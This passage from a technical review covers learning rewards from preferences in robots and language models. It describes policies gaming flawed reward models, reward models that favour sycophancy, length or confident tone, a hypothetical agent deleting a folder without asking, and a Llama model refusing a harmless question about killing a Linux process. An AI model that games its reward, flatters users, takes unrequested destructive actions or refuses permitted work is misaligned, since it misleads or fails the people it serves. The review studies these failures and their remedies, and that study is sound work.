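| Reward | Distance on random behaviour | Distance on expert behaviour | Distance on a mixture | True score of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
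| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

A policy trained on the true reward scored −5.2. Mirage looks almost perfect when judged only on expert behaviour, because experts never go near the spot. The mixture of expert and random actions revealed the flaw because the expert actions often took the agent round a wall and the random actions then led it off the direct path.

EPIC is less reliable for learned rewards than for hand-written ones. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) points out that EPIC pairs situations at random, so a learned reward may have to score impossible moves, such as a robot teleporting across a room. No training data covers such moves, so the scores can be arbitrary. The paper's alternative, DARD, uses a model of how the environment works to stay close to possible moves, and it predicted policy performance better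 than EPIC in two simulated settings. The small differences in the table for feeding with and without wrong labels therefore deserve some caution. Both methods also need a trusted reward to compare with, which nobody has for most real tasks.

### A penalty that failed and a task that worked

Misidentified rewards usually took the policy further from its training data. For instance, hiding the food raised one estimate of this distribution shift from 4.7 to 45.7. Penalising the policy for the shift did not help. Tien and colleagues trained another network to tell recorded behaviour from behaviour seen during policy training, then subtracted its estimate of the shift from the reward. They tried four penalty strengths, from 0.01 to 10, but performance got worse, apparently because the policy could now exploit errors in two networks instead of one.

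In chat training, by contrast, developers calculate the penalty from the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give to each answer, so there is no second learned estimate to exploit. The failure in the robot tasks is therefore weak evidence against that kind of penalty.

The problem was mostly absent from the half-cheetah task. The true reward there depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the reward model received as an input. The learned reward rated a poor runner above a good one with 780 comparisons, rated them about equally with 7,140, and rated the good one higher with 52,326. The policy trained with the most comparisons still ran badly, but this time the cause was the policy training.

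Simple rewards may also help explain why Christiano and colleagues' robots learned so well, along with the repeated feedback discussed in a later section.

### Human labels, camera images and a real robot

Programs generated all of Tien and colleagues' labels. Their standard reward model was small, with two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units. Its inputs were short lists of measurements, and the researchers already knew which ones were relevant. Two projects from late 2026 show that the problem also occurs under other conditions.

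In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) used reward models to plan rather than to train a policy. Their planner starts with a policy that imitates demonstrations. At each step it tries out 256 variations of the next 20 actions in a simulator, scores them with the reward model and takes a weighted average. "Harder" search gives more weight to the highest-scoring plans.

The imitation policy opened a drawer in all ten runs. One of the researchers then compared 300 pairs of clips without knowing in advance which was better. The reward model trained on those answers got 97% of held-out comparisons right, the highest accuracy of any they trained. The robot opened the drawer in all 20 runs with gentle search but failed in all 20 with hard search, pulling at the air about 10 centimetres in front of the handle.

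The problem seems to have come from the 55 pairs that the researcher couldn't tell apart. When a program ordered all 300 pairs correctly, hard search opened the drawer in six of ten runs. When it ordered only the pairs that the researcher had decided, the drawer never opened. Dropping 55 random pairs didn't do the same harm, so planning depended on information in the close pairs. This complicates the advice to ask easy questions, because the comparisons that people find hardest may be the ones that distinguish a near miss from a success.

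Bakshi and Bose also worked out what determines whether search helps. For gentle search with one common type of weighting, the gain in true reward from favouring high-scoring plans is

$$\text{gain} = \rho\,\sigma\,s$$

where $s$ is how far the weights move from treating all plans equally, $\sigma$ is how much the plans differ in true reward, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the learned and true rewards *among the plans being considered*. Held-out accuracy doesn't appear in the formula and turned out to be a poor guide to $\rho$. A drawer reward model trained on 500 simulated labels got 88% of held-out comparisons right, but its $\rho$ was only 0.07.

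Large reward models that work from camera images have a related weakness. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot policy to open the middle one of several drawers, using scores from Robometer, a general-purpose reward model for robots. Success rose by 10 percentage points during training, but the robot also failed more often by opening the wrong drawer. When the reward came instead from a program that checked whether the task was complete, success rose by 14 points and wrong-drawer failures barely changed.

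Robometer scored a random success higher than a random failure 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time when the failure involved the wrong drawer. It had looked accurate overall because most failures were attempts that achieved little, and those are easy to recognise.

The formula behind DPO, which multiplies each probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales, explains the result. At the start, 17% of attempts succeeded and scored 0.64 on average, while 14% opened the wrong drawer and scored 0.61. The rest averaged about 0.18. If every attempt scored the average for its kind and $\beta$ were 0.5, successes would rise to 30% and wrong-drawer failures to 23%. The measured figures were 27% and 25%. A bad outcome can therefore become more common even if it scores lower than success, as long as it scores higher than the average of what it replaces.

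On a real robot arm, policies trained with Robometer in simulation opened the wrong drawer and failed in 24% of trials, up from 8% before training. Luo and colleagues turned their explanation into a check that developers can run before training. Developers let the untrained policy make some attempts, label the results, and see whether the reward model scores any kind of failure above the attempts it would replace. The check was right in all nine of their simulated studies, and they made seven of those predictions before training. However, someone has to think of the type of failure in advance. It also has to occur in the early attempts, and the spinning arm might not have.

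### Separating what always goes together

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz et al., 2026) describes simulated tasks in which a robot had to handle the larger of two cubes. In the training comparisons for each task, the larger cube always had the same colour. When the task was to pull the larger cube, a standard reward model that used camera images got every held-out comparison right. After the researchers swapped the colours, it got 5% right.

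Choosing comparisons more carefully may not solve this. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, created small grid worlds with misleading clues. In some of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples as it moves. In recordings where it walks straight to the goal and stops, calm water predicts success, so a reward model can learn to reward standing still anywhere. Choosing comparisons by information gain or volume removal was often no better than the standard method. Both rules select comparisons whose outcome is uncertain, and there may be none if every plausible reward model relies on the same clue.

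Labellers can help by giving reasons. Hwang and colleagues represent a trajectory as a list of numbers $\phi$ and a stated reason, such as "the cube is larger", as another list $\psi$. They then isolate the part of the trajectory that lines up with the reason:

$$\phi_{\parallel} = \frac{\phi \cdot \psi}{\lVert \psi \rVert^2}\,\psi$$

Training requires this part to explain the labeller's choice, and one version of the method also requires the remaining part to score both options equally. In a test with measurements instead of images as input, and two tasks in which the larger cube had opposite colours, accuracy at picking after the colour swap rose from 60% to 82%. It was still 78% when only a quarter of the comparisons came with a reason. But the reasons were all simulated and correct, and a real labeller may not know or mention why they made a choice.

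Changing the scene is more direct. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026), corrections to a robot arm's movements couldn't show whether a preference concerned a laptop or just the area around it and a nearby cup. When the laptop moved, one of the models learned the right feature. Luo and colleagues repaired Robometer's scores in a similar way. After each simulated attempt, they returned every object the instruction didn't name to its starting position, took new images and scored those instead. An attempt that opened only the wrong drawer then looked as if nothing had happened. Success rose by 14 points, as much as with the program's check, and wrong-drawer failures barely increased. The repair needs no labels, but it needs a simulator that can put the objects back and an instruction that names everything the robot should move.

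## Do language reward models make the same mistake?

Language reward models also learn shortcuts, and a policy trained hard enough to maximise their scores gets worse at doing what people wanted. The failures are usually milder than the spinning arm or the spoon behind the head. A language policy is already competent when this training starts, and developers penalise it for moving far from its starting point. Most of the evidence concerns single answers, and little of it covers agents that work over many steps.

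### Changing one feature of an answer at a time

Labellers may prefer long answers because of their length, or because long answers tend to contain more useful information. Ordinary comparisons can't easily separate these reasons. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) therefore made pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, technical jargon, flattery of the user or vagueness. A language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewrites so that side effects of rewriting would appear in both.

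Three people voted on each pair, with 100 pairs for each feature. Four reward models, all trained on the same public collection of comparisons, disagreed with the majority 39% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. On jargon and vagueness, the rate was above 50%. Averaged across the five features, the exaggerated version had a slight negative correlation with people's choices (−0.12) but a positive correlation with the reward models' choices (+0.36).

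### Causal confusion or human taste?

Jargon is the clearest case of causal confusion. In a sample of the reward models' training data, when only one of two answers contained jargon, people chose that answer 54% of the time. Those answers probably had other strengths, because people liked jargon less when the answers differed in little else, but the reward models still favoured it.

With lists, by contrast, the reward models learned a preference that people really have. When only one answer in the training data used a list, people chose it 66% of the time. In the rewritten pairs, the reward models chose the list 90% of the time and disagreed with the majority on only about 13% of pairs. This preference may be unwise, since some arguments are harder to follow as bullet points, but more comparisons from the same people would only confirm it.

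Flattery falls in between. The reward models chose the flattering version slightly less often than people did, but their choices differed from the majority vote on 41% of pairs. Some of this disagreement must be noise, since each pair had only three votes. Overall, the reward models chose flattery at roughly the right rate but were poor at predicting when people would like it. Chat models acting as judges did much worse, choosing flattery about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

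Agreeing with a user's factual mistake does more harm than flattery does. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) took many prompts that contained a mistake, sampled 64 answers to each that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with public reward models. On a substantial share of prompts, the answers that agreed scored higher on average than the corrections.

Labels can be faulty even when the labeller has good instructions. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), Google's Gemma model compared answers using the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. The researchers then fitted a reward model with a separate weight for each behaviour on a list, and the weight for sycophancy was positive. Because they could read the weights, they could constrain them so that behaviours listed as undesirable never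 added to the score. Penalising sycophancy made the results less sensitive to users' stated opinions.

Labellers who reward agreement cause a different failure from the one in the feeding task, where every label was correct but the reward model drew the wrong conclusion. If a reward model confuses jargon with quality, comparisons that separate the two can correct it. If the labellers themselves reward agreement, someone has to decide that their choices are wrong.

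### Corrections that overshoot

Developers have known for years that reward models tend to favour long answers, but some newer models favour short ones. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school maths questions. Each question had a concise correct answer (171 words on average), a wrong answer (184 words) and a padded version of the correct answer (477 words). A reward model with no length bias should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often, whether or not the correct answer is padded. The oldest of the five preferred the correct answer much more often when it was padded. Several newer models, trained on data chosen to remove the length bias, preferred it less often when it was padded, so they sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

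All five reward models also penalised expressions of doubt. When a correct answer began with a phrase like "I'm not entirely sure", their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were wrong, they gave the higher score to the one that expressed no doubt. A policy trained on these scores would learn to sound certain, which is a problem for an agent that has to report what it failed to check.

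Correcting one bias can also strengthen another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that reward models represent excess length and sycophancy in nearly the same way internally, and that a policy optimized to exploit one also showed more of the other. Some of the correlation between length and reward is legitimate, because scores rise with length when the extra words carry information, so a developer who removes all of it also loses part of what people wanted.

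### How true reward rises and then falls

The robot experiments showed the result at the end of training, while *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens during training. Human labels would have been too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters supplied the true reward. The researchers trained smaller reward models on its preference labels, then optimized against those smaller models.

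They measured how far a policy had moved from the reference model with the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. To calculate it, take the log of the ratio of the policy's probability for an answer to the reference model's, and average this over the policy's own answers. The divergence is measured in nats and is 0 if nothing has changed. One way to optimize is *best-of-n*, which means generating $n$ answers and keeping the one that scores highest. Its divergence is about $\log n - (n-1)/n$.

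With $d$ as the square root of the divergence, the true reward followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the penalty weight in DPO. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.25, the true reward under best-of-$n$ peaks at 1 when $d$ is 2, a KL divergence of 4 nats, reached by choosing from about 150 answers. It falls back to its starting level when $d$ is 4, after choosing from about 24 million. The learned reward keeps rising throughout. Gao and colleagues worked out the best-of-$n$ formula using up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

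Random errors in the reward model don't explain the fall. If a learned score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with equal spread, then half of any gain in the score is real, so the policy improves more slowly than its score but never gets worse. A fall requires a different kind of error, such as relying on a feature that predicts quality in ordinary answers but not in extreme ones. The spoon's position relative to the mouth was such a feature.

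Larger reward models gave better results, which was not reliably true for the robots. More comparisons also helped, but fewer than about 2,000 made almost no difference.

DPO also overoptimizes, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also described DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's preferences used in place of the true reward. Correcting for length did not remove the fall in this measure and may have made it worse.

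### What more comparisons buy

Gao and colleagues couldn't find a neat rule for how the number of comparisons affects the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one. Suppose the true reward of possible answers follows a bell curve with spread $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a divergence of at most $K$ nats, the gain in true reward is limited to roughly

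$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Whichever quantity is smaller sets the limit. Moving further from the reference model is useless once $K$ exceeds $\log(pM)$, because the comparisons don't contain enough information to guide the policy. Doubling the comparisons raises that threshold by only $\log 2$, about 0.7 nats.

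To test the rule, the researchers used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the true reward and trained much smaller ones on $M$ of its preferences, with $M$ ranging from 600 to 300,000. The highest true reward that each small model could reach with best-of-$n$ grew in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, though $\log M$ fitted almost as well for the smallest models. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, raising $M$ from 600 to 300,000 would increase it by 40%.

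Wrong labels did surprisingly little damage. When Aouad and colleagues drew labels at random from the Bradley–Terry model, a third of them changed, but the gain still grew in much the same way. In the robot tasks, getting about 3% of the labels wrong had been enough to make policies much worse. However, Aouad and colleagues only selected or reweighted answers that the reference model had generated. They didn't train a policy, which could have learned to produce answers the reference model almost never generates.

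### Does an accurate reward model produce a good policy?

*The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) calls the underlying problem *objective mismatch*. Developers train a reward model to predict comparisons, train a policy to earn high scores from it, and then evaluate the policy with other tests. They assume that improvement on one of these measures means improvement on the next, but this assumption can fail at any step. For example, a Llama 2 chat model refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which means to stop a program. A reward model that favored caution had presumably given too high a score to words that sound like a refusal.

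They also note that language reward models typically get only 60% to 75% of held-out comparisons right. The robots' reward models were far more accurate, yet robots trained with them still behaved badly, so accuracy can't be compared across settings. The gap in accuracy is probably partly because people disagree about chat answers, whereas a program labelled the robot comparisons without error.

Within language, a reward model's accuracy somewhat predicts how well it chooses answers on other benchmarks. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), including Lambert, built *RewardBench 2*, a test in which a reward model usually has to pick the one good answer out of four. They scored 113 reward models on it, then used each one to choose the best of 16 answers on seven other benchmarks. The correlation between the two sets of results was 0.87.

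The results were different for reinforcement learning. The team trained the same starting model with each of 17 reward models. The starting model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks, and a version trained with DPO on the same kind of comparisons averaged 60.3. Very inaccurate reward models produced worse policies, but those that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the new test produced policies about as good as the DPO version, as long as the reward model suited the policy.

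Even accurate reward models produced much worse results if they were built from a different version of the language model than the policy was, or if their training prompts differed from those used in reinforcement learning. Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly improved the policy. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the recipe of a good reward model and train their own, instead of downloading the top-ranked one.

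The difference between the two uses makes sense. Choosing the best of 16 answers keeps the output distribution within 1.8 nats of KL divergence from the starting model, so the reward model only judges answers that the starting model would plausibly write. Reinforcement learning can move the model much further from its starting point. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had already found that, among the top reward models of the time, higher scores on the first RewardBench correlated with worse results after RLHF.

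*Random Is Hard to Beat* reports the closest parallel to the robot failures. When the paper's weakest judge, a small model called DeBERTa, supplied the labels for online DPO, it often preferred the trained policy's answers more than 90% of the time. Yet some of these policies lost over ten points on general benchmarks. In Fein and colleagues' test, a reward model built on the same network did no better than guessing on maths answers of ordinary length.

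### Teaching a reward model what should not matter

The most direct remedy is to add comparisons in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs where neither answer showed a given bias and rewrote the rejected answer to include it. The labeller's original choice still won, so the reward model saw jargon, for example, on the losing side. After this extra training, disagreement with people changed as follows:

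| Feature | Change in disagreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Flattery | +3.8 |
| Lists | +4.7 |

The method worked well for jargon and vagueness, which the reward models had misjudged. It made results slightly worse for lists and flattery, because the reward models already favored these no more than people did.

This approach only works for biases that somebody has thought of. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, designed a method called Crome that starts from the opposite end. It asks what should matter, and treats everything else as a possible shortcut. Its steps are:

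1. A language model reads a question with its two answers and lists the qualities that should decide between them, such as accuracy or relevance.
2. The same model rewrites an answer to make one of those qualities better or worse, changing as little else as possible. The better version becomes the preferred answer in a new pair.
3. The program attaches an unrelated question to some original and rewritten pairs and labels them as ties. Neither answer is relevant any more, so any remaining difference in score must come from something like length or style.
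4. It keeps the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about.
5. It trains a new reward model on the original comparisons and the new pairs together.

The loss has a term for each kind of pair, where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two answers' scores:

$$L = -\sum_{\text{preferences}} \log \sigma(\Delta)\; -\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{\text{ties}} \big[\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

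The second term is an *invariance penalty*, because it is lowest when a change in style leaves the score unchanged. With $\lambda$ at 1, a tied pair adds 0.69 to the loss if the scores are equal and 1.55 if they differ by 3. The third step matters because the second never changes only the intended quality. Making an answer clearer may also make it longer, and the tied pair then trains the reward model not to value the extra length in itself.

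The researchers compared Crome with an ordinary reward model and with RRM, an earlier method that also adds comparisons unrelated to the question. These are average accuracies on the first RewardBench for reward models that use the Bradley–Terry formula:

| Language model used | Ordinary | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2, 9 billion parameters | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 72.7% | 78.2% | 80.8% |
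| Gemma-2, 2 billion | 65.5% | 67.0% | 72.5% |

The biggest improvement was in safety, where accuracy for the largest model rose from 69% to 84%. On difficult chat questions, Crome did slightly worse than RRM with two of the three models.

Crome also did better when used to select answers. When the reward models chose from four answers, GPT-4 rated Crome's choice higher in 28% of cases and the ordinary reward model's higher in 14%, with ties in the rest. With 32 answers, the figures were 45% and 22%. But choosing the best of 32 answers moves the policy only 2.5 nats from the starting model, and Srivastava and colleagues didn't train any policies with reinforcement learning. Crome also relies on a language model to identify the qualities that should matter. If that model lists a confident tone as one of them, Crome will train the reward model to favor it.

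Other methods change how the reward model represents answers. In 2025, Chaoqi Wang and colleagues proposed penalising statistical differences between the representations of, for example, long and short answers, though developers have to name each unwanted feature first. The reward model in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) gave maths solutions of different lengths almost the same average score, while ordinary reward models scored long solutions much lower.

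Fein and colleagues repaired finished reward models without retraining them. They averaged a model's internal activity on padded answers and on concise ones, and took the difference as a direction $p$ that represents padding. Then they removed that direction from the activity $h$ on each new answer:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

This reduced the biases about length, expressed uncertainty and the order of options. It didn't work well for sycophancy or the preference for particular models' writing styles, and these two biases don't seem to correspond to a single direction.

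### Concepts that a language model already has

Tien and colleagues had to supply the scratching robot's reward model with the concept of a scratch, but a language reward model starts as a pretrained model that already has many such concepts. In *RewardBench 2*, for instance, reward models built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that was good at maths judged maths better than 70-billion-parameter Llama reward models.

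Pretraining therefore removes one cause of failure, but having a concept doesn't determine how a reward model will use it. The reward model in *From Constitutions to Control* had sycophancy as a ready-made input, much like the scratch indicator, and gave it a positive weight. A reward model with more concepts also has more possible shortcuts.

### Two penalties that only look alike

In language training, the policy's reward for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is usually

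$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The second part, averaged over the policy's answers, is $\beta$ times the KL divergence. Developers can calculate this part exactly, whereas Tien and colleagues estimated their penalty with a second network. They kept that network fixed while they trained the policy, so the policy could learn unfamiliar behaviour that the network failed to detect.

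The two penalties also keep a policy close to different things. The robot's recordings ranged from skilled attempts to random movements, so staying close to them didn't guarantee good performance. A language model policy starts as a copy of its reference model, which has usually learned from good answers.

Aouad and colleagues' proof helps explain why staying close to the reference model limits the damage. It limits the gain in true reward to $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, and the same argument limits the loss. A policy within 2 nats of the reference model ($K \le 2$) can therefore be at most two standard deviations worse on average. This assumes that the true reward follows a bell curve, which leaves out rare disasters.

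The penalty doesn't make the reward model more reliable, though. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a policy at a given divergence had the same true reward with or without the penalty. It just stopped the policy from moving as far, much as ending training early would have. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

For a long-running agent, the KL penalty can do very little to discourage a single harmful action. Suppose the reference model deletes a folder without asking in 1% of runs, and the reward model mistakenly scores those runs higher. Changing the policy so that it deletes the folder every time increases the KL divergence by $\log 100$, or 4.6 nats. Averaged over a log of 10,000 tokens, that is less than 0.0005 nats per token, which would be hard to notice. With $\beta$ at 0.05, the value in Malik and colleagues' main experiments, a reward error of 0.23 points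 is enough for the best policy under the penalty to delete the folder in half its runs. An error of 0.5 points raises that to over 99%.

### What is known about agents

There is much less evidence about reward models that judge whole agent runs. The judges in Plan-RewardBench often preferred agents that made unnecessary tool calls, which could be the equivalent of padding. But the benchmark didn't compare runs that differed only in the extra calls, and nobody trained a policy on the judges' choices. Some extra steps are also useful. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a 2026 finding that runs grow longer during reinforcement learning as the policy explores more, and that simply penalising length makes performance worse.

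Developers could repeat the hidden-food experiment with language agents. They would label runs using a program with access to everything, train one reward model on full logs and another on closing messages alone, and then train a policy with each. The second reward model might do nearly as well as the first on held-out comparisons if most closing messages in the data are honest.

In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic found a related result when training the policy itself. They were trying to reduce misbehaviour by older Claude models on a test of fictional dilemmas. Training on similar cases improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Training the model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, a quite different task, cut misbehaviour on the test to about zero. As with the robots' reward models, success on cases that resembled the training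 data did not reliably predict behaviour elsewhere.

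## Does feedback during training prevent these failures?

Anyone who saw the arm spinning or the spoon moving behind the head would have immediately rated it poorly, but the reward models never received that correction because the comparisons had ended before the policies began to train. Collecting comparisons throughout training often helps a great deal, with both robots and chat models. However, it doesn't reliably fix a policy that has already learned to exploit a bad reward, and it is expensive for long-running agents.

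### The Pong player that never tried to score

As the policy improves, it reaches situations that no labeller has judged, so the reward model has to extrapolate. For example, comparisons of an untrained Hopper's falls can't show which of two running styles is better.

Christiano and colleagues tested what happens without feedback during training by collecting all the simulated labels at the beginning. Performance was poor because the reward model captured only part of the true reward. In the video game Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same shots. An untrained policy mostly misses the ball, so the early clips probably contained many points lost and few won.

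Their standard method spreads the comparisons out. On the robot tasks, the labelling rate after $T$ steps of training is proportional to

$$\frac{2{,}000{,}000}{T + 2{,}000{,}000}$$

The labelling rate halves after two million steps and falls to a quarter after six million. Early labels give the policy a sensible start, and later ones cover the behaviour it develops afterwards. On Atari games, the reward model trains only on the latest 3,000 labels, so that labels on new behaviour have enough influence.

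*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) also found that policies persistently exploited errors in the reward model only when the researchers stopped updating the feedback.

### PEBBLE: explore first, then rescore

Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, made continuing feedback go further. Their method has five steps:

1. The robot explores for 10,000 steps without any labels. It earns a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, equal to the log of the distance between its current situation and the $k$-th most similar one on record. This gives the labeller varied movements to compare instead of random twitching.
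2. The labeller compares a batch of clip pairs.
3. The program updates three reward models on all the answers so far.
4. It uses them to rescore every step the robot has ever recorded.
5. The policy trains on old and new experience, and after a set number of steps the process returns to step 2.

Rescoring lets the robot reuse its experience. Christiano and colleagues chose algorithms that learn only from recent behaviour. These algorithms cope well with a changing reward but need a lot of practice. PEBBLE's algorithm also learns from stored behaviour, so it needs less practice, but the stored scores go out of date when the reward model changes. Suppose an early reward model gives a forward lunge 0.8, and later answers show that lunging leads to falls, so the new model gives it 0.1. Without rescoring, the policy would keep learning from the 0.8.

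With 1,400 simulated labels, PEBBLE matched training on the true reward in three simulated walking and running tasks. The 2017 method, updated with a newer learning algorithm, fell short of its own version trained on the true reward, even with 2,100 labels. PEBBLE also matched true-reward training on six robot-arm tasks, but needed far more labels. Four of the tasks, including closing a drawer and opening a window, used 2,500 to 10,000 labels, and the other two used 25,000 or 50,000.

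Removing parts of the method on a four-legged walking task showed that rescoring helped significantly and exploration helped further.

The researchers also gave some feedback themselves. A simulated robot called Hopper learned a backflip from 50 comparisons, where the 2017 project had used 900. Another simulated robot, trained on a standard hand-written reward, got top scores by walking on one leg. With 200 human comparisons, it learned to walk on both legs.

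These are large savings, although the simulated labeller never made a mistake. Lee and colleagues show how to use continuing feedback well, but they didn't test a version with all the labels given at the start, so the 2017 experiment remains the better evidence that continuing feedback is needed.

### Fifty rounds without a cure

In a preliminary experiment in the same paper, Tien and colleagues tested whether continued feedback would correct their misidentified rewards. They trained a reward model on the original recordings, then used it to train a policy. Next, they recorded ten trajectories from the policy, compared them with each other and with the original recordings, and added these comparisons to the training data. They trained the reward model and policy a little further and repeated the process, for 50 rounds in all. Test error was very low at the end, but the policy still performed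 poorly.

A shortage of labels can't explain this. If the experiment began with the largest set of 324 recordings, each round added at least 3,285 comparisons (10 × 324, plus 45 among the new trajectories). By the sixteenth round, the new comparisons would have outnumbered the original 52,326. But each round added only ten trajectories, all from one policy. The reward model could learn that that policy's behaviour was bad and still overrate behaviour the policy hadn't yet tried.

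### Breaking a false clue with old recordings

Chen and colleagues worked on the opposite case, where the developer can ask new questions but can't record new behaviour. To address false clues like the calm water, their method, IMPEC, looks for recordings that expose them, such as one in which the agent stops in the wrong place and the water goes calm anyway.

IMPEC keeps a ranked list of recordings. It picks the new recording whose rank would give the most information about the reward, then has the labeller compare it with a few others until its rank is clear. Placing a recording in a list of 15 takes about four answers if each one halves the remaining positions. IMPEC can then infer how the new recording compares with all 15, because if A beats B and B beats C, A should beat C.

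Each method could use up to 300 comparisons on four of the tasks and up to 600 on the two harder ones. The table gives the average true reward over five runs, and "standard" means comparing random pairs.

| Task | Standard | Information gain on single pairs | IMPEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room | 12.9 | 7.3 | 18.1 |
| Random obstacles | 7.2 | 5.3 | 11.8 |
| Lava | 8.7 | 13.3 | 17.7 |
| Lava, with a goal that moves | 3.5 | 3.6 | 7.2 |
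| Fetching a key | 10.6 | 9.9 | 11.5 |
| Going to a door | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

IMPEC did clearly better on the first four tasks, though only the result for the moving goal is statistically strong. It made little difference in the key-fetching task, and every method failed at going to the door. In a separate test with 25 runs, IMPEC failed twice and the standard method failed six times, a difference that could be due to chance. The standard method needed 1,500 comparisons to become as consistent as IMPEC was with 300.

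So IMPEC makes confusion less common, at least in small grid worlds with few labelling errors. One wrong answer could put a recording in the wrong place and produce many wrong comparisons. IMPEC also needs at least one recording that contradicts the false clue. It could not have corrected the feeding robot if no recording showed a spoon behind the head.

### Why continuing feedback worked for some robots

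The conflict between these results is especially clear for the reaching arm. A version of this task was among the eight that Christiano and colleagues' robots learned from 700 comparisons spread over training. In Tien and colleagues' main experiment, the arm succeeded only 10% of the time, even with 52,326 comparisons of fixed recordings. The projects used different reward models, learning algorithms and clip lengths, so the timing of feedback may not account for all of the difference.

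Feedback also began later in the 50-round experiment. Christiano and colleagues corrected the reward model from the start, and PEBBLE's robots never went more than 20,000 steps between labelling sessions until the labels ran out. Tien and colleagues first trained a policy on a flawed reward, which took a million steps in their main experiments, and then tried to repair both the policy and the reward model. A policy that has spent that long learning to spin may rarely try reaching, so the reward model has few chances to reward it.

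Some tasks may also be too hard for the reward model to represent. If it can't combine its inputs into the idea of a scratch, no number of rounds will help. To tell these explanations apart, someone could repeat the 50 rounds but restart the policy each time.

Even when continuing feedback works, the reward model may be accurate only for the behaviour of the policy it was trained with. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues found in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) that such a reward model can fail to train a new policy from scratch. The new policy may encounter errors in the reward model that the first policy never did. A developer who wants to reuse a reward model should therefore test it on a new policy.

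### Several rounds of feedback for a chat model

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) later tried restarting the policy in experiments with language models, reported in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They ran four rounds of training on single answers. In each round, the latest policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts, and a reward model with 7 billion parameters served as the labeller. They trained a much smaller reward model on its choices, then trained a policy with 410 million parameters.

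After one round of comparisons, the true reward collapsed once the policy had moved about 200 nats from the starting model, but after four rounds it stayed positive at that distance. It did so even when the reward model trained only on the 1,000 newest comparisons, the same number as in the first round, so the benefit came partly from where the comparisons were collected, not just from how many there were. Training on all four rounds together worked best. The gains shrank after the third round, and some overoptimization remained.

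Restarting the policy from the original model in every round worked most reliably. When each round continued from the previous policy, the policy overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered. One would expect this if Tien and colleagues' policy had degraded too far to correct, although tiny language models are weak evidence about robots.

Asghari and colleagues compared different schedules on a larger scale, with a 9-billion-parameter model and up to 200,000 simulated choices. The first version collected every choice from the starting model. A second retrained everything after each 25,600 choices, and a third updated both the reward model and the policy after every 64. Both versions that used fresh answers did much better than the first.

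A fourth version also chose which answers to compare, and needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match what the first version achieved with 200,000. That tenfold reduction combines the effects of timing and selection. The project's better-known figure, a thousandfold reduction, is an extrapolation to a million choices.

Continuing feedback does not guarantee stable training. With frequent updates, earlier versions of this kind of training improved for a while and then got sharply worse. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant to the signal that controls how strongly training reinforces each answer.

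### New answers judged by an old reward model

Results with DPO are mixed. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) found that repeated rounds of DPO on the model's latest answers consistently beat one round on a fixed dataset. But in *CroCo* (2026), a project on training models in several languages, DPO on a fixed dataset improved the score by about 0.6 and kept the gain, while DPO on fresh answers stayed within 0.2 of the starting score.

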